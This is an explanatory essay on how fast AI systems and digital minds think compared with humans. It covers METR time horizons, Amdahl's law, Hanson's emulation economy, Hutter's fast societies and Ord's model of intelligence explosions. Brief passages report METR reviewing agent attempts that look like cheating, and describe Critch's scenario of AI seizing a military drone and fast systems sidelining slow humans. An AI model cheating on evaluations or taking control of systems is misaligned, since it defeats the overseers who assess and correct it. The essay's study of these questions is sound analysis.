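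Zheng and Meister respond to two reasons for thinking that people take in far more than this. The first is that people seem to see a sharp, detailed scene, which Zheng and Meister call an illusion because people see fine detail only near the centre of their gaze. The second is that the brain may absorb much more unconsciously. They answer this with an experiment on kittens raised among vertical stripes. The stripes reorganised part of the kittens' visual cortex, but learning that most lines are roughly vertical takes only about two bits. The experiment shows that a visible change in the brain can reflect very little information, though not that all unconscious learning involves so little.

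The exact human rate is also in dispute. Zheng and Meister's own table lists reading at 28 to 45 bits a second and speech at 39. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) calls the 10-bit figure contested and cites an estimate of about 52 for cognition. The dispute matters little to Zheng and Meister's main point, because all of these rates are tiny next to the billion or so bits a second that the senses collect. But an estimate of how many times faster AI works than people would shrink fivefold if the human figure were 50 instead of 10.

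A deeper problem, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, is that the measure counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task. A mathematician who thinks for a week and then writes down one correct line would score almost zero.

A model generating 100 tokens a second produces about 375 bits a second by the calculation used for typing, or 37 times the typist's rate. This comparison adds no information to the one in words per minute, because both speeds are multiplied by the same number of bits per word. The Taalas chip reaches about 64,000 bits a second, more than a typist sped up 1,000 times, but the small 2024 model it runs can't do what a person could with a thousand years to think.

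The estimate is more useful for explaining why people are slow. Zheng and Meister point out that the senses process huge amounts of information in parallel, but that people can follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider possible moves one after another. Machines don't have to share this limit, and Zheng and Meister expect people will eventually have to keep off roads built for faster machines. In *Import AI 384*, Clark considers this difference in thinking speed the best argument that AI is dangerous.

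### How long whole tasks take

Employers care more about how soon an AI system finishes a task than about how fast it produces text. The best-known measurements of whole tasks come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, but they are easy to misread. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours. This does not mean that the models worked for 27 hours, or that they did 27 hours of work in one hour.

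METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to an AI agent, a model that can run programs and use other tools, and fits a curve for the agent's chance of success against the time people needed. The agent's 50% time horizon is the human completion time at which the curve gives it a 50% chance of success.

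The horizon therefore measures difficulty in units of human time. A model's horizon could grow from one hour to 27 hours without the model getting any faster. An agent also can't reach a long horizon by doing many short jobs, since METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

The human times are uncertain. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, notes that METR had to guess these times more often for the longest tasks. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data and found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people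 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but that difficulty rises steadily with human time beyond 30 minutes.

METR reports that AI agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on tasks they complete successfully. It doesn't publish exact times, because these depend heavily on which company runs the model and how the agent is set up. "Several" presumably means between three and ten. At five times human speed, an agent would finish a task that takes a person 27 hours in a little over five hours.

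METR says much of this advantage comes from taking fewer actions, not only from writing faster. An agent has less to look up, and it can often write a program in one go where a person would build it up by trial and error.

The comparison makes the agents look faster than they would often be in practice. The professionals started each task with no background, like a new employee, and someone who already knew the project would be quicker, narrowing the agents' lead. The figure also leaves out failures. Suppose an agent takes a fifth of the human time but succeeds on only half its attempts. If a program can check the answer immediately, the agent needs two attempts on average, so its speed factor falls from 5 to 2.5. If a person has to check every answer, the factor may fall much further.

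For some work, AI and human speeds can't be usefully compared because the models can't do the work well enough. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### From single tasks to a whole organisation

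The speed-up is smaller still for an organisation that uses AI throughout its work. METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times wouldn't be surprising. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Outsiders can't easily check METR's estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

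| Type of work | Rough speed factor in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reacting in live conversation | 0.1 to 0.7 |
| Writing text, strongest models against an advanced typist | about 20 |
| Writing text, a small model on a specialised chip | about 6,400 |
| Well-defined software tasks that the agent completes | perhaps 3 to 10 |
| An AI company's overall research progress | about 1.7 from AI |
| Designing useful new AI tests | none, because the models fail |

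AI systems have a smaller speed advantage on whole tasks than on writing, and much of the difference comes from waiting. Suppose a job takes a programmer ten hours, eight of them spent thinking and typing and two spent waiting for tests to run. A model that does the thinking and typing 20 times faster finishes that part in 24 minutes, but the tests still take two hours. The whole job takes 2.4 hours, about four times faster than the programmer. Even if the model did its part instantly, the job would get done only five times faster.

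Agents also stop whenever they search the web, open a file or click a button, because they need the result before they can continue. On a set of office tasks, Artificial Analysis counted 24 turns per task for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. Operating ordinary software takes especially long. OpenAI estimates from simulations that Astra needs about 40 minutes per task in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, compared with about 75 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also sped up the software that connects the model to the computer, and on another test, Mind2Web, the new model and software together finished tasks 1.9 times faster than before.

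Waiting for people can take longer than running the AI system. When METR evaluates a model, its agents make about 1,000 attempts at the tasks, which should take about a day. In practice the evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, because equipment breaks, tasks need fixing, and several people have to review any attempt that looks like cheating.

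## How would fast and slow minds deal with each other?

Today's AI systems lose time waiting for people, and a mind running 1,000 times faster than a human would lose far more. If a person took one minute to answer a question, the fast mind would wait 16.7 subjective hours. If the person spoke at 150 words a minute, the fast mind would hear a new word about every seven subjective minutes, and a one-hour meeting would last almost six subjective weeks.

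The person couldn't follow the fast mind if it spoke at its natural pace, because a one-minute speech would be over in 0.06 seconds. The fast mind would have to slow its voice down or send text. The text would reach the person within four seconds, even if the mind spent an hour of its own time writing it.

### Ways to avoid the wait

Two emulations that run at different speeds can talk at the faster one's pace. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson suggests that the slower one could move to faster hardware for the conversation. A biological human can't do this, so the fast mind has to adjust.

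Slowing down is cheap if Hanson is right that an emulation's cost is proportional to its speed. If a subjective hour costs $10, attending a one-hour meeting would cost $10,000 at 1,000× human speed and $10 at human speed. A mind waiting for an email could pause, or run so slowly that it costs little more than its storage. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* gives Hanson's middle estimate of the slowest speed worth using as about a ten-billionth of human speed.

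The greater drawback is that while the mind spends an hour in the meeting, its colleagues running at 1,000× get through six weeks of work. It could avoid this by leaving a copy to talk to the human while the original carries on. After the meeting, the copy could return to full speed and spend a subjective hour briefing the original, which would take 3.6 seconds of real time.

Sending a human-speed copy to talk with a human works well for one meeting but less well for a long relationship. If the original runs 1,000 times faster than a human, a copy that stays at human speed for a calendar year falls 999 years behind its fast colleagues. If the original instead sends a fresh copy each morning, the human meets someone who has aged 2.7 years since the day before and may barely remember what they discussed. Hanson expects emulations who often talk to humans to run near human speed. They would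 then know the humans well but would lose touch with the fast society they were supposed to represent.

A fast mind could also talk to many people in turn. In each real second, a 1,000× mind could give a thousand people one subjective second each. This would take no less computation than running a thousand copies at human speed, but a single mind would hear every conversation.

All these methods depend on the fast mind wanting to talk. Sandberg (2018), in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, points out that the slowest participant sets the pace of an interaction, which gives fast systems a reason to deal mostly with one another. Organisations already sideline people who respond slowly, and engineers design software to make as few requests as possible to its slowest parts.

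### The view from inside and outside

Hutter describes what a speed-up would be like for the minds taking part, whom he calls insiders, and for the biological humans watching, whom he calls outsiders.

The insiders live in a virtual world that runs on the same computers as they do. If those computers double in speed, the insiders think twice as fast, but their virtual clocks, weather and neighbours also move twice as fast. Nothing seems to change unless they can see the physical world, which now appears to move at half its former speed. Hutter says the people in it look slower "but not dumber".

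In an extreme scenario, digital minds keep doubling their speed, and each doubling takes them the same amount of subjective time, so it takes half as much calendar time as the one before. An endless subjective future would then fit into a finite amount of calendar time, and the outside world would seem to slow to a halt. Any real computer would reach physical limits well before that.

The outsiders lose track in stages. At first they can record what happens and replay it in slow motion, but one day of a 1,000× mind's life takes 2.7 years to watch, so they fall further behind every day. Later, their recording equipment can't keep up either. Eventually they can measure only coarse statistical or physical properties of the whole system, such as how much heat it gives off. Hutter compares this to watching a black hole from a safe distance.

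### Would conversation become impossible?

Hutter concludes that intelligent interaction between insiders and outsiders becomes impossible "after a brief period". Speed alone doesn't justify this conclusion because, as Hutter says, the insiders might choose to talk in slow motion and feed the outsiders information as fast as they can absorb it.

That might be enough at 1,000×. At the average reading speed of 238 words a minute, a person who reads for eight hours gets through about 114,000 words, the length of a fairly long book. Each day's book would cover about 2.7 years of the fast society's history, enough to follow its main events. At 1,000,000×, each book would have to cover 2,700 years, about as long as the time from Homer to the present. The conversation would convey too little to be useful only if the speed factor kept rising, as Hutter assumes it would.

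Hutter's other argument is that a digital society has good reasons to compress its data, and perfectly compressed data looks exactly like random noise. This is a good reason to think that outsiders couldn't eavesdrop, but it doesn't prevent conversation. Encrypted web pages also look like noise in transit, and the reader's computer turns them back into ordinary text. Insiders who wanted to be understood could likewise let outsiders decode their data.

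Hanson replied to Hutter in *Hutter on Singularity* with two historical cases. Farming societies changed faster than the foragers around them, and industrial cities changed faster than the farmers around them. Outsiders found the new societies harder to understand as change sped up, but there was no sharp point at which understanding became impossible. These cases make a sudden break seem less likely, but they are only a partial guide to digital minds, because farmers and factory owners thought at the same speed and a farmer's child could move to the city and learn its ways.

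Hutter allows one exception to his conclusion if intelligence has an upper limit, as it does in tic-tac-toe, and humans are already fairly close to it. More advanced minds would then differ from us mainly in speed and in what information they had. Outsiders could understand events by replaying them in slow motion, as long as their equipment could still record them. Hutter thinks humans are probably not that close to the limit.

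Emulations could meet the exception without any such limit. If nobody can usefully redesign them, as Hanson assumes, they will think much as people do, and a human could follow a slow replay of an argument between two of them, though they might need an interpreter. English speakers today can't read the English of a thousand years ago without training, and a society running 1,000 times faster than ours could go through that much change in a calendar year. The claim that interaction ends is therefore much stronger for AI systems that keep growing more intelligent than for sped-up people.

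### More thought, less information

The discussion so far has assumed that the insiders' surroundings speed up with them. A fast mind that deals with the physical world at its usual speed has more time to think about each observation but gets less information per hour of thought. Hutter notes that someone whose colleagues suddenly worked faster would have the reverse experience.

A camera that takes 60 pictures a second gives a mind running at 1,000 times human speed a new picture every 17 subjective seconds. The mind would need 60,000 pictures a second to see smooth motion, and each would contain only a thousandth as much light. Sandberg explains that the world therefore looks dim and noisy to fast sensors. Internet connections also seem slower, because a link that carries a billion bits a second delivers only a million per subjective second.

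Extra thought can't always make up for missing facts. Sandberg gives the example of oil prices, which jumped in 2013 after the Israeli military tweeted about the Yom Kippur War of 40 years earlier. Traders who stopped to check the news risked acting too late. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would have had plenty of time to reread the tweet and notice that it was about an anniversary. But if the tweet had been ambiguous, the faster mind could not have got an answer from anyone in Israel sooner than a human trader could.

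### Distance

Fast minds can't talk naturally with each other unless they are close together. Hanson calculates that emulations can meet comfortably in virtual reality if signals take less time to travel between them than they take to react. For minds running 1,000 times faster than a human, the limit is 15 kilometres. Light covers that distance in 50 microseconds, which feels like 50 milliseconds to them, so a round trip feels like a tenth of a second.

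The maximum distance is inversely proportional to speed:

| Speed factor | Maximum distance for natural conversation | One-way signal halfway round the Earth | One-way signal to the Moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 15,000 km | 0.07 subjective seconds | 1.3 subjective seconds |
| 10× | 1,500 km | 0.7 subjective seconds | 13 subjective seconds |
| 1,000× | 15 km | 67 subjective seconds | 21 subjective minutes |
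| 1,000,000× | 15 m | 18.5 subjective hours | 15 subjective days |

These figures are for light travelling through a vacuum by the shortest route. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 70% of that speed, according to Sandberg, which cuts the 15 kilometres to about 10.

A 1,000× mind that wants to talk freely with as many others as possible therefore has to live in a crowded place. Hanson expects most emulations to live in a few very dense cities, with tall centres packed with computers. The pipes needed to cool them would fill about half of each city's volume, and may bring in ice slurry and carry out water close to boiling.

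Emulations could meet anywhere in such a city without moving their hardware, but a half-hour delivery of physical goods across town would take three subjective weeks at 1,000×. Hanson therefore expects factories to make most things close to where they are needed, and expects very little interest in space travel.

### Why a fast mind might want a tiny body

A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would find a human-sized robot frustratingly slow to control. A half-second arm movement would seem to last more than eight minutes. Moving the arm 1,000 times faster would probably break it, and would take a million times as much energy because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed.

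Smaller bodies respond faster. When a person swings an arm or shifts their weight, the movement naturally takes a fraction of a second, and human reactions are about fast enough to control it. For many mechanical systems, response time is proportional to length, so a body a thousand times shorter responds a thousand times faster. This is why Hanson gives an emulation that runs 1,000 times faster than a human a body about a millimetre tall. The computer running its mind could be much larger and control the body by radio from nearby.

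A person who fell a distance equal to their own height would hit the ground in about 0.6 seconds. The millimetre-tall body would take about 18 milliseconds, which its mind would experience as 18 seconds, so gravity would seem weak. Wind would seem much stronger because the body would have so little weight for its surface area. The body also couldn't lift a teacup or open a door, so a fast mind that wanted to work with human-sized objects would still need human-sized machines, and would have to wait for them. *Superintelligence 5* mentions that a fast mind could instead live in a virtual world.

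### A slow-motion video

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, illustrates these differences with a video that shows people in slow motion as a train comes to a stop. They move so little that it could almost be a photograph. Critch asks the viewer to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting 10 million times faster than humans, who would seem to them more like plants or rocks than people.

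Critch had tried the argument on about 30 people and shown the video to about half of them. Everyone seemed more thoughtful after hearing the comparison with plants, and those who watched the video also seemed to spend considerably longer thinking of their own ideas about how things could go wrong. The trial was informal and Critch judged the reactions, so it suggests at most that the video is persuasive.

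Some readers objected that the exercise makes it seem as if actions would speed up as much as thoughts. An AI that took over a military drone might choose a target a hundred times faster, but the drone would still fly at its usual speed. The 10 million figure also compares the speeds of transistors and neurons, not of whole minds. One reader worked out from the video's frame rates that it slows events down only about 26 times, so a mind 1,000 times faster than a human's would see people move almost 40 times more slowly than they do on the screen.

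The video illustrates well how people might look to a fast mind that was watching and thinking, but it is misleading about how quickly that mind could build a factory or win a war.

### Speed classes

Hanson expects emulations to settle at a few standard speeds, because emulations that frequently talk to each other do better if their speeds match. He puts the standard speeds about a factor of eight apart. If one group ran at 1,000× human speed, the next group up would run at 8,000× and the next group down at 125×. If a 125× mind paused for one subjective minute, a 1,000× mind would wait eight subjective minutes.

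Even if a subjective hour costs the same at any speed, some minds would have reasons to run slowly. A mind running at 8,000× must be within about two kilometres of everyone it wants to talk to, and room for hardware in that area is expensive. Emulations that operate physical machines also gain little from thinking much faster than the machines can move.

Managers gain more from speed. In *Fast Em Bosses*, Hanson argues that a faster mind can out-think the other side in a negotiation, and that one very fast manager could do the work of a thousand or more managers who would otherwise have to coordinate with each other. He imagines firms with a single very fast and very rich boss. The managers below would speed up temporarily to attend meetings. They would be expected to let the boss inspect their emotions, while the boss's feelings stayed hidden.

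Hanson concludes that speed would become a mark of status, with emulations at each standard speed forming something like a social class. Faster emulations would tend to be richer, win more arguments and hold the most important jobs, all of which bring status today. This seems plausible for emulations that keep human attitudes, but there is less reason to expect it of other digital minds.

Groups of fast minds might also grow apart culturally. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* argues that cultures split when new ideas appear locally much faster than they can spread. For most of history, news took weeks or months to reach distant places, and languages broke up into dialects. Today a message and its reply can cross the world in 200 to 300 milliseconds. To a mind running at 1,000×, that would feel like three to five minutes, which is no worse than exchanging emails. At 1,000,000×,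 it would feel like two to three and a half days, which the essay compares to the world before the telegraph.

Keith Henson asks in *Transhumanism and the Human Expansion into Space* how much delay a society can tolerate before it breaks up. According to Hanson's reply, *Henson On Ems*, Henson assumed that a conversational delay of two subjective seconds would determine the physical size of a culture. In that time, light travels 600 kilometres for minds running at 1,000× human speed, but only 600 metres for minds at 1,000,000×. Hanson rejects the assumption as unreasonable, and history supports him, since people held empires and religions together for centuries with letters that took weeks to arrive.

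Differences in speed would probably divide cultures more than distance would. In one calendar year, minds running at 125× human speed would live through 125 subjective years, and minds running at 8,000× would live through 8,000. Even if the two groups shared a city and read the same news, the faster group's language, habits and beliefs would have 64 times as long to change.

Biological humans would be the slowest group, and some might choose to become digital. Karnofsky's *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)* describes a scenario in which people become digital because a job offer requires them to work at the same speed as their digital colleagues. Young adults are among the first to switch, and their parents follow to keep spending time with them. Eventually nearly everyone the reader knows is digital, and the reader has to decide whether to join them.

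## Would a thousand years of history fit into one?

A society of minds running 1,000 times faster than humans would live through 1,000 subjective years in every calendar year. A thousand years of history would not necessarily happen in that year.

The compression argument starts from the claim that history consists mostly of people thinking, talking and learning. Inventors have ideas and rivals copy them, rulers and voters change their minds, and children grow up with different habits from their parents. On this view, all this takes years because human brains are slow. If digital minds did nearly all of it at 1,000× human speed, in virtual cities where schools, markets and elections ran at the same pace, each step would take a thousandth of the time. A biological human who took a two-week holiday would miss 38 years of events, and in one year the digital society would change as much as Europe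 has since the 1020s.

A thousand years of history would fit into one if minds running a thousand times faster did almost everything that shapes history and everything they depend on sped up with them. But technological progress is limited by the speed of experiments, and physical output by the speed of factories, so both would speed up much less than thought and culture.

### Thought, culture and politics

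Thought speeds up by definition, and culture and politics could speed up almost as much as long as the fast minds mostly deal with each other. At a thousandfold speedup, a four-year term of office would last 35 hours. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson argues that emulations would typically run fast enough to fit a career of a century or more into the time the economy takes to double. If the economy doubled every month, ten months would contain ten doublings and at least ten subjective centuries, which Hanson calls "a whole age of change".

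Those centuries might still contain less cultural change than ten centuries of human history. Hanson expects short-lived copies, or "spurs", to do most of the work. An emulation copies itself for a task that may take an hour, and the copy then ends or retires. The hour counts as subjective time, but nobody remembers it if the copy ends. Hanson also expects children to be rare and most emulations to have a subjective age of 50 or more. Human societies change partly because young people replace old ones, which would happen less often among emulations.

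### The part of the work that has to wait

Technology depends on events outside anyone's head. Amdahl's law, a formula from computer engineering, gives the overall gain when only part of a job speeds up:

total speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent thinking, and *s* is the speed factor. The remaining share, 1 − *p*, was spent waiting for things that don't speed up, such as experiments, deliveries and building work.

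A ten-year research project might involve nine years of thinking and one year of waiting for experiments. A mind running 1,000 times faster than a human's would finish the thinking in just over three days, but the experiments would still take a year, so the whole project would go about ten times faster.

| Share of time spent thinking (*p*) | Total speed-up at *s* = 10 | At *s* = 1,000 | At *s* = 1,000,000 |
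|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2× | 2× |
| 0.9 | 5.3× | 9.9× | 10× |
| 0.99 | 9.2× | 91× | 100× |
| 0.999 | 9.9× | 500× | 999× |
| 1 | 10× | 1,000× | 1,000,000× |

Extra speed soon stops helping much, because faster thinking doesn't shorten the time spent waiting. If a tenth of the original time was waiting, the overall speedup can never exceed 10×, and a 1,000,000× mind does barely better than a 1,000× one. For 1,000× minds to fit even 500 years of technological development into one year, waiting could have taken up only a thousandth of the original time, or less than nine hours a year.

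Nobody has measured *p* for technology as a whole. It must be close to 1 in pure mathematics and much lower in biology. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, explains that growing cells can take days or weeks, animal experiments can take months, and studies of people often take years. He imagines millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners and work at 10 to 100 times human speed, but guesses that they would make biology about ten times faster, fitting 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten.

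The formula treats the work as a single sequence, but many experiments can run at the same time. If nobody needs the result of one experiment to design the next, a thousand laboratories can do a thousand experiments in the time it takes to do one. Amodei thinks many and perhaps most of the major discoveries in biology are independent in this way. He is therefore open to 1,000 years of progress happening in five to ten years, but is "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year".

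Although both scenarios involve at least 100 years of progress per calendar year, these two views are consistent if discoveries come with a fixed delay. Researchers have to wait for one round of experiments before they can plan the next, so they make little progress in the first year, however many experiments they run at once.

### Could fast thinkers shorten the wait?

Researchers who could think a thousand times faster would probably run different experiments. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that if experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of human research on choosing the most useful ones and analysing the results. Digital researchers could also reuse old data, replace some experiments with simulations, and eventually have robots run the rest.

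If better planning cut the waiting in the ten-year project from a year to 37 days, the whole project would take about 40 days, and the speed-up would rise from 10× to 92×. Even if the planning required ten times as much thought, the project would take only about a month longer, and the speed-up would still be 53×. In Amdahl's formula, cutting the wait to a tenth raises *p* from 0.9 to 0.99.

The history of gene editing suggests that faster thinking could speed up some fields more than you would expect from the length of their experiments. CRISPR, now a standard gene-editing tool, comes from the immune system of bacteria. Amodei points out that biologists had known about this system since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it on any gene. If they lacked only the idea, faster thinkers might have found it much sooner. But this is easy to say in hindsight, and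 nobody knows how many similar discoveries remain.

To fit a thousand years of technology into one, waiting time would have to shrink a thousandfold along with thinking time. That is hard to imagine in medicine. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in nine months, and Amodei thinks about two months might have been enough. He allows about a year from start to finish for a typical drug that works well, which a mind running 1,000 times faster would experience as a thousand years. Extra thought also can't replace missing data. Particle physicists already have many theories, but too few accelerator results to choose between them.

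Amodei expects AI to find ways around many of these obstacles over time, for example by developing laboratory tests that replace experiments on animals. Building and testing these methods would also take time, so the share of time spent waiting would fall gradually, and history would probably be compressed least in the first years with fast minds.

### When speed doubles itself

Digital minds could also increase their own speed by researching better computers, which could produce the endless doubling in Hutter's extreme scenario. Hutter quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's 1996 version of this argument. Chalmers and Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), both trace it to Solomonoff.

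Suppose computer speeds double every two years because each doubling takes researchers two years of work. AI systems that think at human speed then take over the research, and the first doubling still takes two years. The researchers now run on computers that are twice as fast, so they do the next two years of work in one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months, and the one after that takes three:

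2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

The total never exceeds four years, however many doublings it includes. After *n* doublings, the researchers run at 2<sup>*n*</sup> times human speed and 4 ÷ 2<sup>*n*</sup> years remain. They reach 1,000× about a day and a half before the end of the fourth year, and 1,000,000× about two minutes before. They pass every finite speed before the four years are up, so a graph of their speed becomes vertical, which mathematicians call a singularity.

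Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite in this way. Something would stop the process, so the practical question is how far it would get first. Even if the curve held for only the first ten doublings, the researchers would go from human speed to about 1,000 times that.

The argument assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of thought, but improving chips has taken more and more researchers and money as the easier improvements have run out. It also assumes that a doubling consists entirely of thought, but new chips have to be made and installed, so Amdahl's law applies here as well. If that work took a tenth of the original two years, no doubling could ever take less than about ten weeks.

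### Why the rise would not be vertical

Ord shows that such a minimum rules out a singularity. He uses "generation time" to mean the calendar time each generation of machines takes to build a better one.

Economists often leave this time out. They describe the loop with a smooth equation such as

rate of improvement = *k* × *A*<sup>*r*</sup>

where *A* is the capability of the AI systems and *k* is a constant. If *r* is 1, capability grows exponentially, doubling again and again in the same length of time. If *r* is even slightly more than 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve becomes vertical at a definite date. But the equation assumes that each tiny improvement immediately helps to produce the next. A real chip or AI model arrives after months or years of work and can't help to design anything until then.

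Ord therefore treats progress as a staircase, which can get steeper because each step adds more capability or because each step takes less time. If every step takes at least three months, only a limited number can happen before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so capability can't become infinite by then.

A vertical rise requires infinitely many steps in a finite time. The steps must shrink towards zero quickly enough for their total length to stay finite, as in 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …. Steps of 1 year, ½ a year, ⅓ of a year, ¼ of a year and so on shrink too slowly, so their total grows without limit. Ord proves that capability becomes vertical if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Even adding the same small improvement each generation is enough if the generations shorten fast enough.

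The table shows how the doubling argument changes if no generation can take less than three months.

| Doublings | Speed factor | Calendar years with no minimum | Calendar years with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2× | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4× | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 8× | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 16× | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 5 | 32× | 3.875 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,024× | 3.996 | 5.25 |
| 20 | about 1,000,000× | just under 4 | 7.75 |

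The researchers are running at 32× at the end of the fourth year, when speed would become infinite in the original argument. From then on, their speed doubles every three months, which is ordinary exponential growth of sixteenfold a year. Going from 32× to 1,000× takes 15 months instead of about six weeks.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times could get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI system can redesign the software around it in seconds, but such changes affect only a small part of the system, and their benefits would soon run out if nothing else improved. Training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord considers it plausible that growth would speed up while AI shortened generation times, settle into a fast exponential once they could get no shorter, and finally level off.

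Ord points out that even a steady tenfold speed-up, without an explosion, would bring a decade of AI progress every year and many of the same dangers.

Part of this loop already exists. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) presents evidence that AI is speeding up the company's work on AI, though no system can yet design and develop its successor by itself. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it increasingly helps build the next generation.

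Companies and governments could also set a minimum generation time. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. If all research stopped during the wait, 14 days per generation would add 20 weeks to the ten doublings that lead to 1,000×, and 90 days would add almost two and a half years. The real delays would be shorter because people and older models would keep working.

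### A century in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse defend a milder compression, which doesn't depend on any mind being fast. They argue that AI will probably bring a hundred years of technological progress in less than ten, unless the world agrees to slow down.

Their argument depends on the total amount of research done by people and AI. They measure AI research effort by how many human researchers it would take to make the same contribution. In early 2025, they estimated that AI research effort was growing at least 25-fold a year, because each year models of a given ability were getting ten times cheaper to run and companies had 2.5 times as much hardware to run them on. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. Once AI does as much research as people do, which they think likely within two decades, the total will start to grow almost as fast as the AI part.

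Progress grows more slowly than research effort. New ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and people working on the same problem at the same time often duplicate each other's work. Allowing for both effects, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that research effort would have to grow about 600-fold over ten years to produce a century of progress. They raise this to 10,000-fold to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year after it matches the human total, or about ten million-fold in a decade, which is far more than the 10,000-fold required.

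The argument would still work if AI systems thought no faster than people, as long as there were enough of them. In this calculation, a million AI researchers at human speed count for as much as a thousand at 1,000× human speed. Fast researchers would have some advantage, since ten people might duplicate work that one person working ten times faster would do only once. MacAskill and Moorhouse also mention that a fast AI could concentrate on one problem for the equivalent of thousands of human lifetimes.

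The same reasoning gives much less support to fitting a thousand years of progress into one. If research effort has to grow by 4% a year to keep technology advancing at its present pace, a thousand years of progress would take at least 1.04<sup>1,000</sup> times as much effort, or about 10<sup>17</sup> times. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's aggressive scenario, where AI also improves its own software, effort grows by a factor of 10<sup>14</sup> in a decade. By this rough calculation, that is enough for at most about 800 years of progress over the decade, or an average of 80 years per calendar year.

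Hanson is more sceptical about what extra research can achieve. On Overcoming Bias, he discusses the claim that a million top researchers, each running at 1,000,000×, could do three centuries of AI research in a tenth of a second. He replies that in some cases progress has risen only with the square root of the number of researchers. That doesn't refute the claim, because three centuries of research would still take only about eight hours. His stronger objections are that the team would do the work of a trillion people, which no economy could afford until it had grown enormously, and that most innovation comes from outside formal research.

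Slow experiments are also a problem for the idea that a century of progress could fit into a decade. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy subjects could supply a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics made no progress. Such a century would be very different from the last one, when people had to build and test much of what changed their lives, including penicillin, jet aircraft and nuclear weapons.

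MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate a tenfold pace by imagining the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the decade after 1925. The first non-stop flight across the Pacific happens in late 1925. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926, and the first atomic bomb test follows about 200 days later. The Second World War lasts about seven months. The Cuban Missile Crisis begins in late 1928 and lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929.

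If history ran a thousand times faster, the twentieth century would take about five weeks. The Second World War would last a little over two days, and the Cuban Missile Crisis about 19 minutes.

If everything sped up equally, the same events would simply happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry because people would not speed up. They compare the tenfold case to a century of normal length in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, leaving them much less time to make good decisions.

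### Factories that make workers

Hanson predicts much faster economic growth than this, but he writes that emulations' ability to run faster than humans "should not much increase growth".

This fits his assumption that a subjective hour costs about the same at any speed. The economy needs more hardware to do more total work.

Growth speeds up in Hanson's scenario mainly because factories can make workers. Today, factories can make machines much faster than families can raise and educate people, but extra machines are of limited use without people to run them. When workers are emulations, factories can make the computers they run on, and operators can fill those computers with copies of workers who already know the job. The economy can then grow about as fast as its factories can reproduce themselves. Hanson estimates that it would double every few weeks, based partly on how long factories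 today take to produce their own mass.

His other evidence is historical. According to figures that Hutter quotes from Hanson, the economy doubled about every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years in the farming era, and every 15 years since the Industrial Revolution. The doubling time fell by a factor of almost 280 at the first transition and 60 at the second. Another fall in that range would reduce it to between three weeks and three months. This is consistent with the estimate from factories, but two transitions are a very small sample.

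Hanson extrapolates from past eras in a similar way and suggests that the emulation era would last only a year or two, which is one or two thousand subjective years for minds running at 1,000×. He therefore agrees that about a thousand years of culture would fit into a calendar year, though he doesn't think speed would drive the economy.

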